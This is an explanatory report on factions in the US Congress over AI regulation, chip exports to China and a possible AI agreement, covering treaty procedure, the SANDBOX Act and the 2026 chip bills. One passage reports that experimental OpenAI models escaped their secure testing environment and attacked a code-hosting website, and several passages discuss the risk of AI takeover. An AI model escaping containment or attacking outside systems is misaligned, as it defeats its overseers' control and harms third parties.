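# Factions in the US Congress on AI regulation, competition with China and international AI agreements, 2023–2026

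## How Congress would decide on an AI agreement

The United States Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 members and a Senate with 100. Since 2023, members have disagreed about how far federal law should restrain the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and how to stay ahead of China in AI. More recently, they have also disagreed about whether the United States should accept limits on AI under agreements with other countries, including China. Both parties are internally divided on these questions.

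A modest agreement might commit two governments to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far more ambitious one, in which states would postpone developing AI far more capable than humans until they have adequate safeguards, which could take decades. It lays out a staged path because governments are unlikely to sign the full version soon. Congress's role in either agreement would depend on the legal form the president chose.

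### The routes to a commitment

American law uses "treaty" for only one kind of binding agreement between states, though diplomats use the word for all of them, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. An Article II treaty, named after the part of the Constitution that provides for it, needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. That is 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 senators can block it. The House does not vote on it.

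A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it to the full Senate or take no action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty still in committee when a Congress ends carries over to the next one, unlike a bill. On the floor, a simple majority can amend the text or attach reservations to the Senate's consent. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the reservations, and the other party must accept them too. So 51 senators who disliked an AI treaty with China could probably block it without voting it down, by adding terms that Beijing would refuse.

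Presidents mostly avoid treaties, which make up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

The second route is a congressional-executive agreement, which relies on ordinary legislation passed by both chambers. Congress can authorise the deal in advance, approve it after signature, or authorise negotiations but require a vote on the result. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form. The legislation needs a simple majority in each chamber on the final vote, though the Senate usually needs 60 votes to reach that stage.

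Under the third route the president makes a sole executive agreement on the strength of the office's own constitutional powers, and Congress does not vote at all. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example. (Presidents also make executive agreements under treaties the Senate has already approved, but no existing treaty obviously covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.)

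| Form | House | Senate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | No vote | Two thirds of those present | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majority | Majority, usually after 60 votes to end debate | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Sole executive agreement | No vote | No vote | 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |
| Non-binding instrument | No vote | No vote | 1975 Helsinki Accords |

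It is unclear whether an AI agreement would go to the Senate as a treaty. Presidents have traditionally submitted arms control agreements that way, and senators have defended this practice. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" only as treaties. Federal law, however, allows such limits either by treaty or by further legislation. Congress used legislation in 1972 to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement, which set the first strategic arms limits with the Soviet Union for five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent agreement.

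A president could therefore present an AI accord as arms control or as the regulation of commerce. The choice matters because a deal might win 60 senators and a House majority but not 67 senators. The State Department weighs eight factors in choosing a form, including the risks to the nation as a whole, the effect on state laws and the preference of Congress. An agreement with real limits on AI development would carry national risks and might well conflict with state AI laws, and both considerations favour a treaty. But the department has wide discretion, and judges have not intervened. When opponents of the North American trade deal sued, arguing that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question and declined to decide it.

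An agreement the president makes alone is quicker to conclude but much weaker. Mulligan notes that these sole executive agreements are legally secure when the subject belongs exclusively to the president, such as the recognition of foreign governments. On other subjects, courts may consider Congress's view, and it is unclear whether they would give effect to an agreement Congress opposes. Only Congress can change domestic law, so a president who promised China that no American company would train a model above a certain size would need a statute to hold an unwilling company to it. A far-reaching AI agreement would almost certainly come before Congress at some point, whatever it is called.

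Non-binding deals avoid most of this process. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 nations signed in 1975, created no legal duty but still carried political weight. Since September 2023, the executive branch has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, except those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An understanding about military AI could therefore be exempt.

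### Why the president has to want it

The Supreme Court has said that only the president, not Congress, has the power to negotiate international agreements. In the U.S. Senate's interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, a former Senate legal drafter says that Senate consent is necessary but not sufficient for a treaty. The president decides which agreements to submit as treaties, and may decline to ratify one even after the Senate has approved it.

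Congress can call for an agreement in a non-binding resolution. Such resolutions helped to start the negotiations that produced the North Atlantic Treaty and the World Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). Congress can also promise a fast-track vote on an agreement if the president pursues the objectives that members set and keeps them informed, as it long did on trade. Ordering a president to negotiate is legally doubtful. One federal appeals court struck down a statute that required the Secretary of State to seek a convention on sea turtles. Congress has kept passing such orders, and presidents have sometimes announced that they will treat them as advice.

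Members have more power to obstruct an agreement. In 2015 Congress passed a law requiring the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, for congressional review, and it could pass a similar law for AI. The Senate can also delay nominations. Rynearson recalled a Foreign Relations chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments unless the president submitted a particular agreement as a treaty.

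Leaving an agreement is easier than joining one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel holds that the president alone may withdraw the United States from a treaty, and courts have mostly left the question to the president and Congress. China would therefore have to consider whether the next president would keep an agreement. This gives a president some reason to seek a vote in Congress even where the law may not require one, because a successor would find it harder to drop an agreement that Congress had approved.

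### Cloture, the veto and the defence bill

Senators can hold up most business by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote that requires three fifths of all senators, normally 60. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Cloture also applies to treaties, but any treaty with the 67 votes to pass has the 60 needed to end debate, so a filibuster mainly delays it.

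The president can veto a bill that Congress has passed, but Congress can override the veto with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Donald Trump has promised to use the veto against the Democrats' agenda, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). The veto matters for AI rules that Congress wants and Trump does not. It would hardly matter for an agreement he had personally negotiated, because he would want the implementing bill to pass.

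These hurdles explain the importance of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s. Few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces, so a measure that could never win two cloture votes on its own can pass as part of the NDAA. The bill for fiscal year 2021 included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a system to coordinate federal AI research. It also authorised federal subsidies for chip factories for the first time. Trump vetoed that bill, partly because it left in place online platforms' legal protection from lawsuits over their users' posts. Congress overrode the veto, the only time it did so in his first term. Congress included the rules on reporting non-binding deals in the bill for 2023, and members have since used the NDAA to pursue limits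 on chip sales to China.

The drawback is that party leaders and the two Armed Services committees settle much of the text in private and can drop a provision between drafts without a vote.

### The committees

If a president sent an AI agreement to the Senate as a treaty, the Foreign Relations Committee would be the main committee to consider it. If the agreement were instead introduced as legislation, it could go through half a dozen committees. The Senate Commerce Committee handles technology and most bills to regulate AI companies. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, which forbid or require licenses for sales of goods such as advanced chips to other countries. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles the larger share of technology regulation, and Foreign Affairs handles export controls. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes its version of the National Defense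 Authorization Act. An agreement that covered both chips and the training of models would give several committee chairs a chance to stop it.

Most of those chairs change party in January 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) names the expected chairs as Chris Coons of Delaware at Senate Foreign Relations, Jack Reed of Rhode Island at Senate Armed Services, Gregory Meeks of New York at House Foreign Affairs and Adam Smith of Washington at House Armed Services. Coons moves up because Jeanne Shaheen, who championed the 2010 New START nuclear treaty with Russia, is retiring. CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* lists Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, among the incoming chairs.

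Committee chairs also investigate. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena on their own authority, according to Jenner & Block's law firm alert *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Under the current rules, the chairs of Senate Banking and Senate Commerce generally need the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. A House chair could therefore demand an AI company's internal documents more easily.

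### Who has held Congress

In 2023 and 2024 Republicans had a narrow majority in the House, Democrats had a 51–49 majority in the Senate counting the independents who sat with them, and Joe Biden was president. In the 2024 elections Donald Trump won the presidency, and Republicans won the Senate by 53 to 47 and kept the House by 220 to 215.

The elections of 3 November 2026 reversed that in Congress. Democrats took nine Republican Senate seats and will have a caucus of 56, including two independents, according to Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* By 4 December they had also won 260 House seats, with two races still undecided. The last majority of that size was elected in 1990, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*.

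Even so, Democrats remain four votes short of cloture and much further from overriding a veto. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might move far enough from the Democrats' starting point to attract a dozen or more Republicans, because so few senators are centrists. If that holds for AI, either bills will pass with broad Republican support or very few will pass.

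### From forums to factions

Congress began by studying AI at length. Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer ran them with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and left the writing of rules to the committees. In December 2024 a House task force under Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu issued 89 recommendations and favoured regulating AI sector by sector, through existing agencies. Members could endorse nearly all of this without taking a side, which is one reason it is weak evidence of how they would vote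 on a hard question.

The sides became clearer from 2025, and five groups recur. Deregulatory Republicans want few federal rules on AI and want to stop states from making their own, usually through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. China hawks in both parties put denying China advanced technology ahead of trade or accommodation. Conservative populists are Republicans who distrust the large technology companies and would restrain them by law. Safety-minded members of either party sponsor measures to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. Progressive tech critics want to limit the AI industry's power and its effects on workers, consumers and energy costs. Many members belong to more than one group. A senator can be a China hawk on chips and a conservative populist on chatbots, and the two labels together may predict the senator's positions better than either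 one alone.

A recorded vote is the best evidence of which faction a member belongs to, because it commits the member to an exact text and opponents can use it at the next election. A vote on an amendment to remove a clause on chips from the NDAA shows a lot about a member's position on that clause, while a vote for the whole bill shows almost nothing about it. Lopsided votes are also weaker evidence than they look, since members often join the winning side once the result is clear.

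Sponsoring a bill shows what a member is willing to put in writing. But most bills never reach a vote, so a sponsor can take a bold position at little risk, and cosponsoring someone else's bill carries even less risk. Letters have no legal force and are useful mainly for showing which members will stand together in public, sometimes across party lines. Statements are the easiest to make and to take back. But they may be most of the available evidence on how members view a binding AI agreement with China, because members cannot vote on a text that no president has submitted.

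The new Senate adds to the difficulty because nearly a fifth of its members are incoming, according to CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in*. A few have records in Congress. Sherrod Brown of Ohio served in the Senate until January 2025, and Chris Pappas of New Hampshire and Harriet Hageman of Wyoming come from the House. Those who have never served in Congress can be judged only by their campaign statements and their work in earlier jobs.

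## Republicans who want few rules on AI

Deregulatory Republicans argue that the United States is in a race with China to lead in AI, and that American regulation is one of the more likely reasons it would lose. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has made this argument at the greatest length. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and several committee chairs share this view.

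### The case against regulation

Cruz uses the early internet as his model for AI policy. He told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Washington had deliberately regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s and that an American boom followed. Europe, he said, chose heavy rules and fell behind as a result. By his account, the two economies were virtually the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

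That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Cruz credits part of the gap to shale oil and gas, which has nothing to do with internet law. Europe's best-known digital rules, such as the data protection law that took effect in 2018, came when American companies already dominated the market. His figures on AI are more relevant. He said at the hearing that companies in the European Union get 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of the American share, and that a European Commission report blames regulation.

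Cruz particularly dislikes rules that make a company get permission before it releases a product. In 2023 he accepted that AI carries risks but said that Congress did not understand them well enough to judge, according to *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, an opinion article of September 2025, he added that regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals, because only the largest can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to deal with complicated rules.

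He says state laws make this worse because companies face different rules in each state. He counts more than a thousand state AI bills and calls them duplicative, since criminal, contract, child safety and consumer protection law already apply to AI. That seems right for many ordinary harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because courts award damages after the event and a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

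House Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee also complained about uneven state rules in 2025, when they backed a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce official said at one of the committee's hearings that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Europe made its rules uniform by passing the AI Act, the kind of law Cruz wants to avoid.

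The argument depends mostly on its premise about China. Cruz believes that the country that leads in AI will shape the world order of this century, and that a Chinese victory would spread surveillance and coercion. If a lead brings lasting economic and military power, a rule that delays American companies by even six months could do permanent damage, but if followers can catch up later, the same rule would do little harm beyond the delay itself.

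Cruz has applied this reasoning even to the risk that AI escapes human control. He once asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over, and Musk put the chance at 10 to 20 percent within ten years. According to Government Technology, Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026), a hostile newsletter, reports that he repeated the line to Politico in September 2026. His preference makes sense if the robots obey the country that built them, but it does not address Musk's fear that they would escape anyone's control.

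Cruz does support laws against particular misuses of AI. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. At two conferences in September 2025, he called it the only modern law regulating AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *'We Must Do Both'*. Such misuses have an identifiable victim, and laws against them leave companies free to develop whatever models they like.

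### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz's main bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies ask for relief from federal rules that get in the way of AI. He introduced it in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one for all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the bill.

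The text, which AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets out this procedure:

1. A company applies to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names each federal rule it wants waived or changed, and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks and how it would reduce those risks. The director can also file an application without waiting for a company to ask.
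2. Within 14 days the director sends the application to the agency that enforces the rule.
3. The agency has 90 days to approve or refuse, and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it has no objection.
4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide and can approve the waiver over the agency's refusal.
5. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks, and must report any harm to consumers within 72 hours. Only then does the waiver take effect.
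6. The waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for ten years in all, and the director must agree to each renewal unless circumstances have changed or the company has broken the agreement.

While the waiver lasted, the government could not punish the company for breaking the waived rule, provided the company kept to its agreement. Consumers could still sue for damages, and the director could revoke the waiver if the company broke its terms and did not fix the breach. Each year the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal. Senators could not filibuster the motion to take up such a repeal, but the bill sets no limit on debate after that. The programme would end after 12 years.

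Cruz says a sandbox does not excuse a company from the law in general. A critic quoted in Common Dreams replied that the bill removes oversight while the large technology companies refuse to be open about the risks of advanced AI. The bill's bigger change is that it would let a White House official grant a waiver that an agency, such as one that regulates medical devices, had turned down on safety grounds.

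The bill would do little now for companies that build frontier models, because few federal rules restrict them, but it could matter a good deal if Congress later passed more. The waivers cover even rules that a statute expressly requires an agency to make, so a company might be able to apply for relief from regulations that carried out an AI agreement with China, unless Congress exempted those regulations. The bill also defines a health and safety risk narrowly, as one "likely to cause" injury, death or serious harm to health. Read literally, this definition would exclude a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster.

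### House leaders and the September warnings

House leaders have supported some federal law on AI, provided it is light. In March 2026 Johnson, Scalise and the chairs of the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science committees promised to act on a framework that the Trump administration had just released, saying that Congress had to take action to beat China (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Four days later Johnson summed up the House's approach for an audience of lawmakers and technology executives as "regulate only where we must" (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2026). That July the Science chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race depends on smart policy, not government control.

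Events in September challenged these Republicans' view of how much regulation was necessary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had reported that experimental models broke out of their secure testing environment and attacked a website that stores code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk echoed the call.

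Johnson answered that the companies could choose to slow down on their own. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". He also signalled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past the election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

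The two halves of Johnson's answer are hard to reconcile. He thinks the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it. By the same logic, a company that slows down alone can expect a rival to overtake it, and that rival may also be American. Self-regulation could still work for minor precautions that every company would take anyway, but slowing down means losing ground to competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to do it first.

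Trump went much further than Johnson. In six social media posts on 14 September, he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, and compared it to climate change warnings and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them. He also made a different argument, that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

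Vice President JD Vance and Johnson backed the president, though Johnson was milder, saying that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Republican voters are less united than the leadership. Trump blamed the backlash against AI on Democrats, but polling that week found that 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centres, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026). Someone can oppose a data centre over electricity bills without worrying about AI takeover, so the figure is weak evidence of support for safety rules.

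Some Republican senators rejected the word "hoax". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said that the industry should start something like the Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate itself and what it needed from government so that rule-breakers would face consequences. He said Congress could then put some of those rules into law. This meets part of the objection to Johnson's version, because a company that slowed down would have some protection against one that did not. But the companies would still write the first draft of the rules, and Tillis is retiring.

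Other senior Republicans did not dismiss the danger, but none promised a vote. John Thune, the majority leader, said he was still working with Klobuchar on an AI bill but did not know if it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day.

### Foreign rules and foreign influence

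Cruz objects to international AI rules even when they come from American allies. In November 2024 he wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about a San Francisco conference on AI safety hosted by the British government's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. Cruz argued that the Centre was lobbying American officials and should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Registration would have required it to disclose its foreign ties and funding to the Justice Department.

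In the letter, Cruz also attacked the Biden administration for working with European governments on AI without clear direction from Congress. The administration had signed a memorandum with Britain on testing AI models and joined a Council of Europe treaty on AI. Cruz complained that it had not given Congress the memorandum or submitted the treaty to the Senate. He thought European rules would lead to government control of speech and "set the U.S. behind China". He would presumably also want the Senate to vote on an AI treaty with China, which would then need 67 votes.

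He has kept this position. In his 2025 framework, which outlines the AI laws he wants, he promised to "counter excessive foreign regulation of Americans", according to Roll Call (2025). House Republicans share the complaint. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing that September, the chairman, Darrell Issa of California, entered Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris in the record, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads*. In it, Vance had criticised foreign governments for regulating American technology companies.

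By 2026 the group was suspicious of China as well as Europe. Rep. Gooden, a Texas Republican, wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or chip exports should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Cruz said around the start of September that China was using networks of automated accounts to turn Americans against data centres, according to Benzinga's *Ted Cruz Warns Beijing Is Using Bot Farms* (2026). If he is right, Beijing wants the United States to slow down alone, which is a good reason to be wary of a one-sided slowdown but little evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on itself.

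Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican in the House, said in September 2026 that UN-style governance of AI would be "disastrous" because he does not trust China (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). He accepted that the government should manage the risk, but thought that a country aiming for zero risk would lose.

### If China paused too

Johnson's claim that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge assumes that China would carry on. If China did, he is probably right. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, disputed that assumption at an event where Arrington also appeared. He compared China to a water skier behind an American motorboat. Chinese developers build on American models and have much less computing power, he argued, so they would slow down too. This may be a good reason to doubt that China would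 race ahead, but it does not show that the United States would keep its lead, because China could still catch up while American development was stopped.

The claim that a pause hands China the lead would fail if both countries accepted the same limits and kept to them, because China would not gain on the United States. In September 2026, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, on guardrails for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

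Deregulatory Republicans can reply that China would refuse an agreement. Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Stan (2026) noted in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump did not say where Xi had said so. Hyams points out that China tightly regulates the use of AI, but an agreement would be about limiting the development of the best models. China's rules on use do not prove that it would accept such limits, and only negotiation would settle the question.

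They can also reply that China would cheat, which is Arrington's worry. The concern is serious, but distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union when it agreed to the SALT I limits in 1972, and each side used satellites to count the other's missile launchers. An agreement with China would need Washington to catch a violation before China had gained much from it. AI is harder to check than missiles in at least one respect, because satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Better methods might also let a country make progress with fewer chips. In his reported remarks, Arrington does not say what inspections might satisfy him.

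A third reply would apply even if inspections were perfect. The United States is ahead, so equal limits would require it to give up a race it expects to win. Someone who agrees with Cruz about what the winner gets could reasonably refuse to exchange a likely win for a certain draw. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how likely the race is to end in disaster for both sides. In his posts, Trump treats that chance as roughly zero, and on that view no agreement is worth signing. Cruz treats the risk as real, so he has more reason to change his mind if he comes to think that an American system could escape control as easily as a Chinese one.

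## Members of both parties who want to keep advanced chips from China

Cruz and Johnson fear that regulation will end the United States' lead in AI, while China hawks fear that selling advanced chips to China will. The hawks want to keep China from getting these chips, which developers use by the tens of thousands to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, is the leading designer of the chips.

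### Why the hawks care about chips

The hawks believe that computing power limits progress in AI. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, and better engineering makes up for only part of a shortage. China has plenty of engineers and electricity but cannot yet make enough good chips. The United States and its allies control most of the supply. American companies design the best chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, according to Faisal (2026) in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. The hawks therefore see American chip sales as supplying China with what it is least able to make for itself.

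Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, said in September 2026 that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", Roll Call reported. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December that somebody would win the race and that the United States could not sit it out, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

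Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made a narrower argument at the same hearing. She wants to rein in AI development at home, but she said that, whatever people think about regulation, she had not met a single American in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. A member can accept Warren's argument without believing in a race, which helps explain why the group is so broad.

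The strength of the argument depends on how soon China could make comparable chips itself. If that is ten years away, every sale is a concession, but if it is two years away, a ban mostly gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, because their customers can no longer buy from Nvidia. The hawks respond that the US should restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips, and the two restrictions are much stronger together than either would be alone.

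Republican senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Jim Banks of Indiana and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska each lead one of the 2026 chip bills. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania backs a provision on the remote use of chips. In the House, Brian Mast of Florida chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar of Michigan chairs the select committee on China. The most prominent Democrats in this group are Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

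The Republicans' record is better evidence of conviction than the Democrats'. Democrats gain politically by calling Trump soft on China, and Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference on the subject while Xi was visiting Washington. Banks has less to gain, because he is trying to restrict a policy that a president of his own party chose.

### The dispute with the White House

The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence and which buyers get one, so a president can change the policy without Congress. Trump has done so repeatedly. In April 2025 his administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. Three months later it let them resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Trump then agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the first licences followed in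 May 2026. The administration has tried to stop smugglers from taking Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China through other countries.

There is a serious case for selling China the older chips. Nvidia can spend the revenue on research, and Chinese developers who build their software around American hardware have less reason to help Nvidia's Chinese rivals improve. Roll Call describes the administration as trying to balance national security against American dominance of the world market.

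Schumer says Trump is the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and called Trump's export controls the most rigorous in modern history. Both men are exaggerating. Biden also let Nvidia sell some chips in China, so the sales Trump has allowed are less of a break than Schumer suggests. Desai's claim is hard to defend because the Trump administration has loosened some of the controls.

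In November 2026 Mast's committee published the Commerce Department's licensing records. The department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The total included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after they had their licences.

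Those figures probably overstate what China received. Inquisitr notes that nobody could immediately say how many of the chips had arrived. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter, and it has since stopped selling the licensed H200s. The records are better evidence of what the administration was willing to allow, which the hawks want to change by law.

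### How the hawks lost in 2025

The hawks' first big attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which Banks and Warren tried to put into the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Before exporting advanced chips to China, a company would have had to show that American customers had been able to buy them first. Supporters could present this as help for American startups that were short of chips, but it might have worked almost like a ban in a year when demand far exceeded supply.

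The Senate put the measure in its version of the defence bill, but the final text left it out. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

The GAIN AI Act failed without any member having to vote against it, so its defeat is good evidence of Nvidia's influence with the White House and party leaders, but not of how many members agreed with the company.

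### What the 2026 chip bills would do

In 2026 the hawks came back with three bills. These are the terms as Faisal reported them on 4 December, after months of negotiation:

| Bill | Leading senators | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
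| MATCH Act | Ricketts, Schumer, Jim Risch of Idaho, Kim | Allies get 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make little immediate difference to Blackwell sales, because the government already tries to keep those chips out of China. But it would change who decides, so Trump could no longer offer the chips to Xi in a trade deal.

The 30-day review probably gives Congress less power than it appears to. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn such executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress reviews large arms sales in a similar way and has never blocked one through a resolution of disapproval. Unless the final text gets round this, hawks would need two thirds of each chamber to stop a licence that the president wanted to grant. The review would still require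 the administration to tell Congress about licences in advance, whereas Mast had to publish the existing ones himself.

The bill also covers remote access. Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border, but a Chinese developer can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. Scott said at the December hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If such rentals remain allowed, a ban on selling chips to China could mostly move the developers' work to Malaysia. McCormick supports the bill's language meant to stop them.

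Cotton's Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would require exporters to tell the government if a chip had left its intended location or been tampered with. One fairly simple way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

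A smuggler could disconnect the chip. The exporter would know from the lost signal that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. "Inventory monitoring" could also mean something weaker, such as an occasional stocktake. And tracking does not prevent remote access, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it without moving it from its approved location.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The Commerce and State departments would first ask allied governments to adopt export controls like the American ones. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. The main targets are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

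The bill also covers servicing, meaning repairs, software updates and training. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so a limit on servicing affects equipment that China already owns. Earlier versions would have banned servicing of restricted machines outright, but under the December terms a company such as ASML would need American permission to service them.

Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Before negotiators softened the servicing rule, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The Dutch objection is partly about money, but *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government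 also considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The hawks are relying on allied control of the supply chain, so a bill that allies resent carries some risk for the hawks too.

### Into the defence bill again

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. No member went on record on Nvidia's side, although a lopsided vote can overstate support for a bill.

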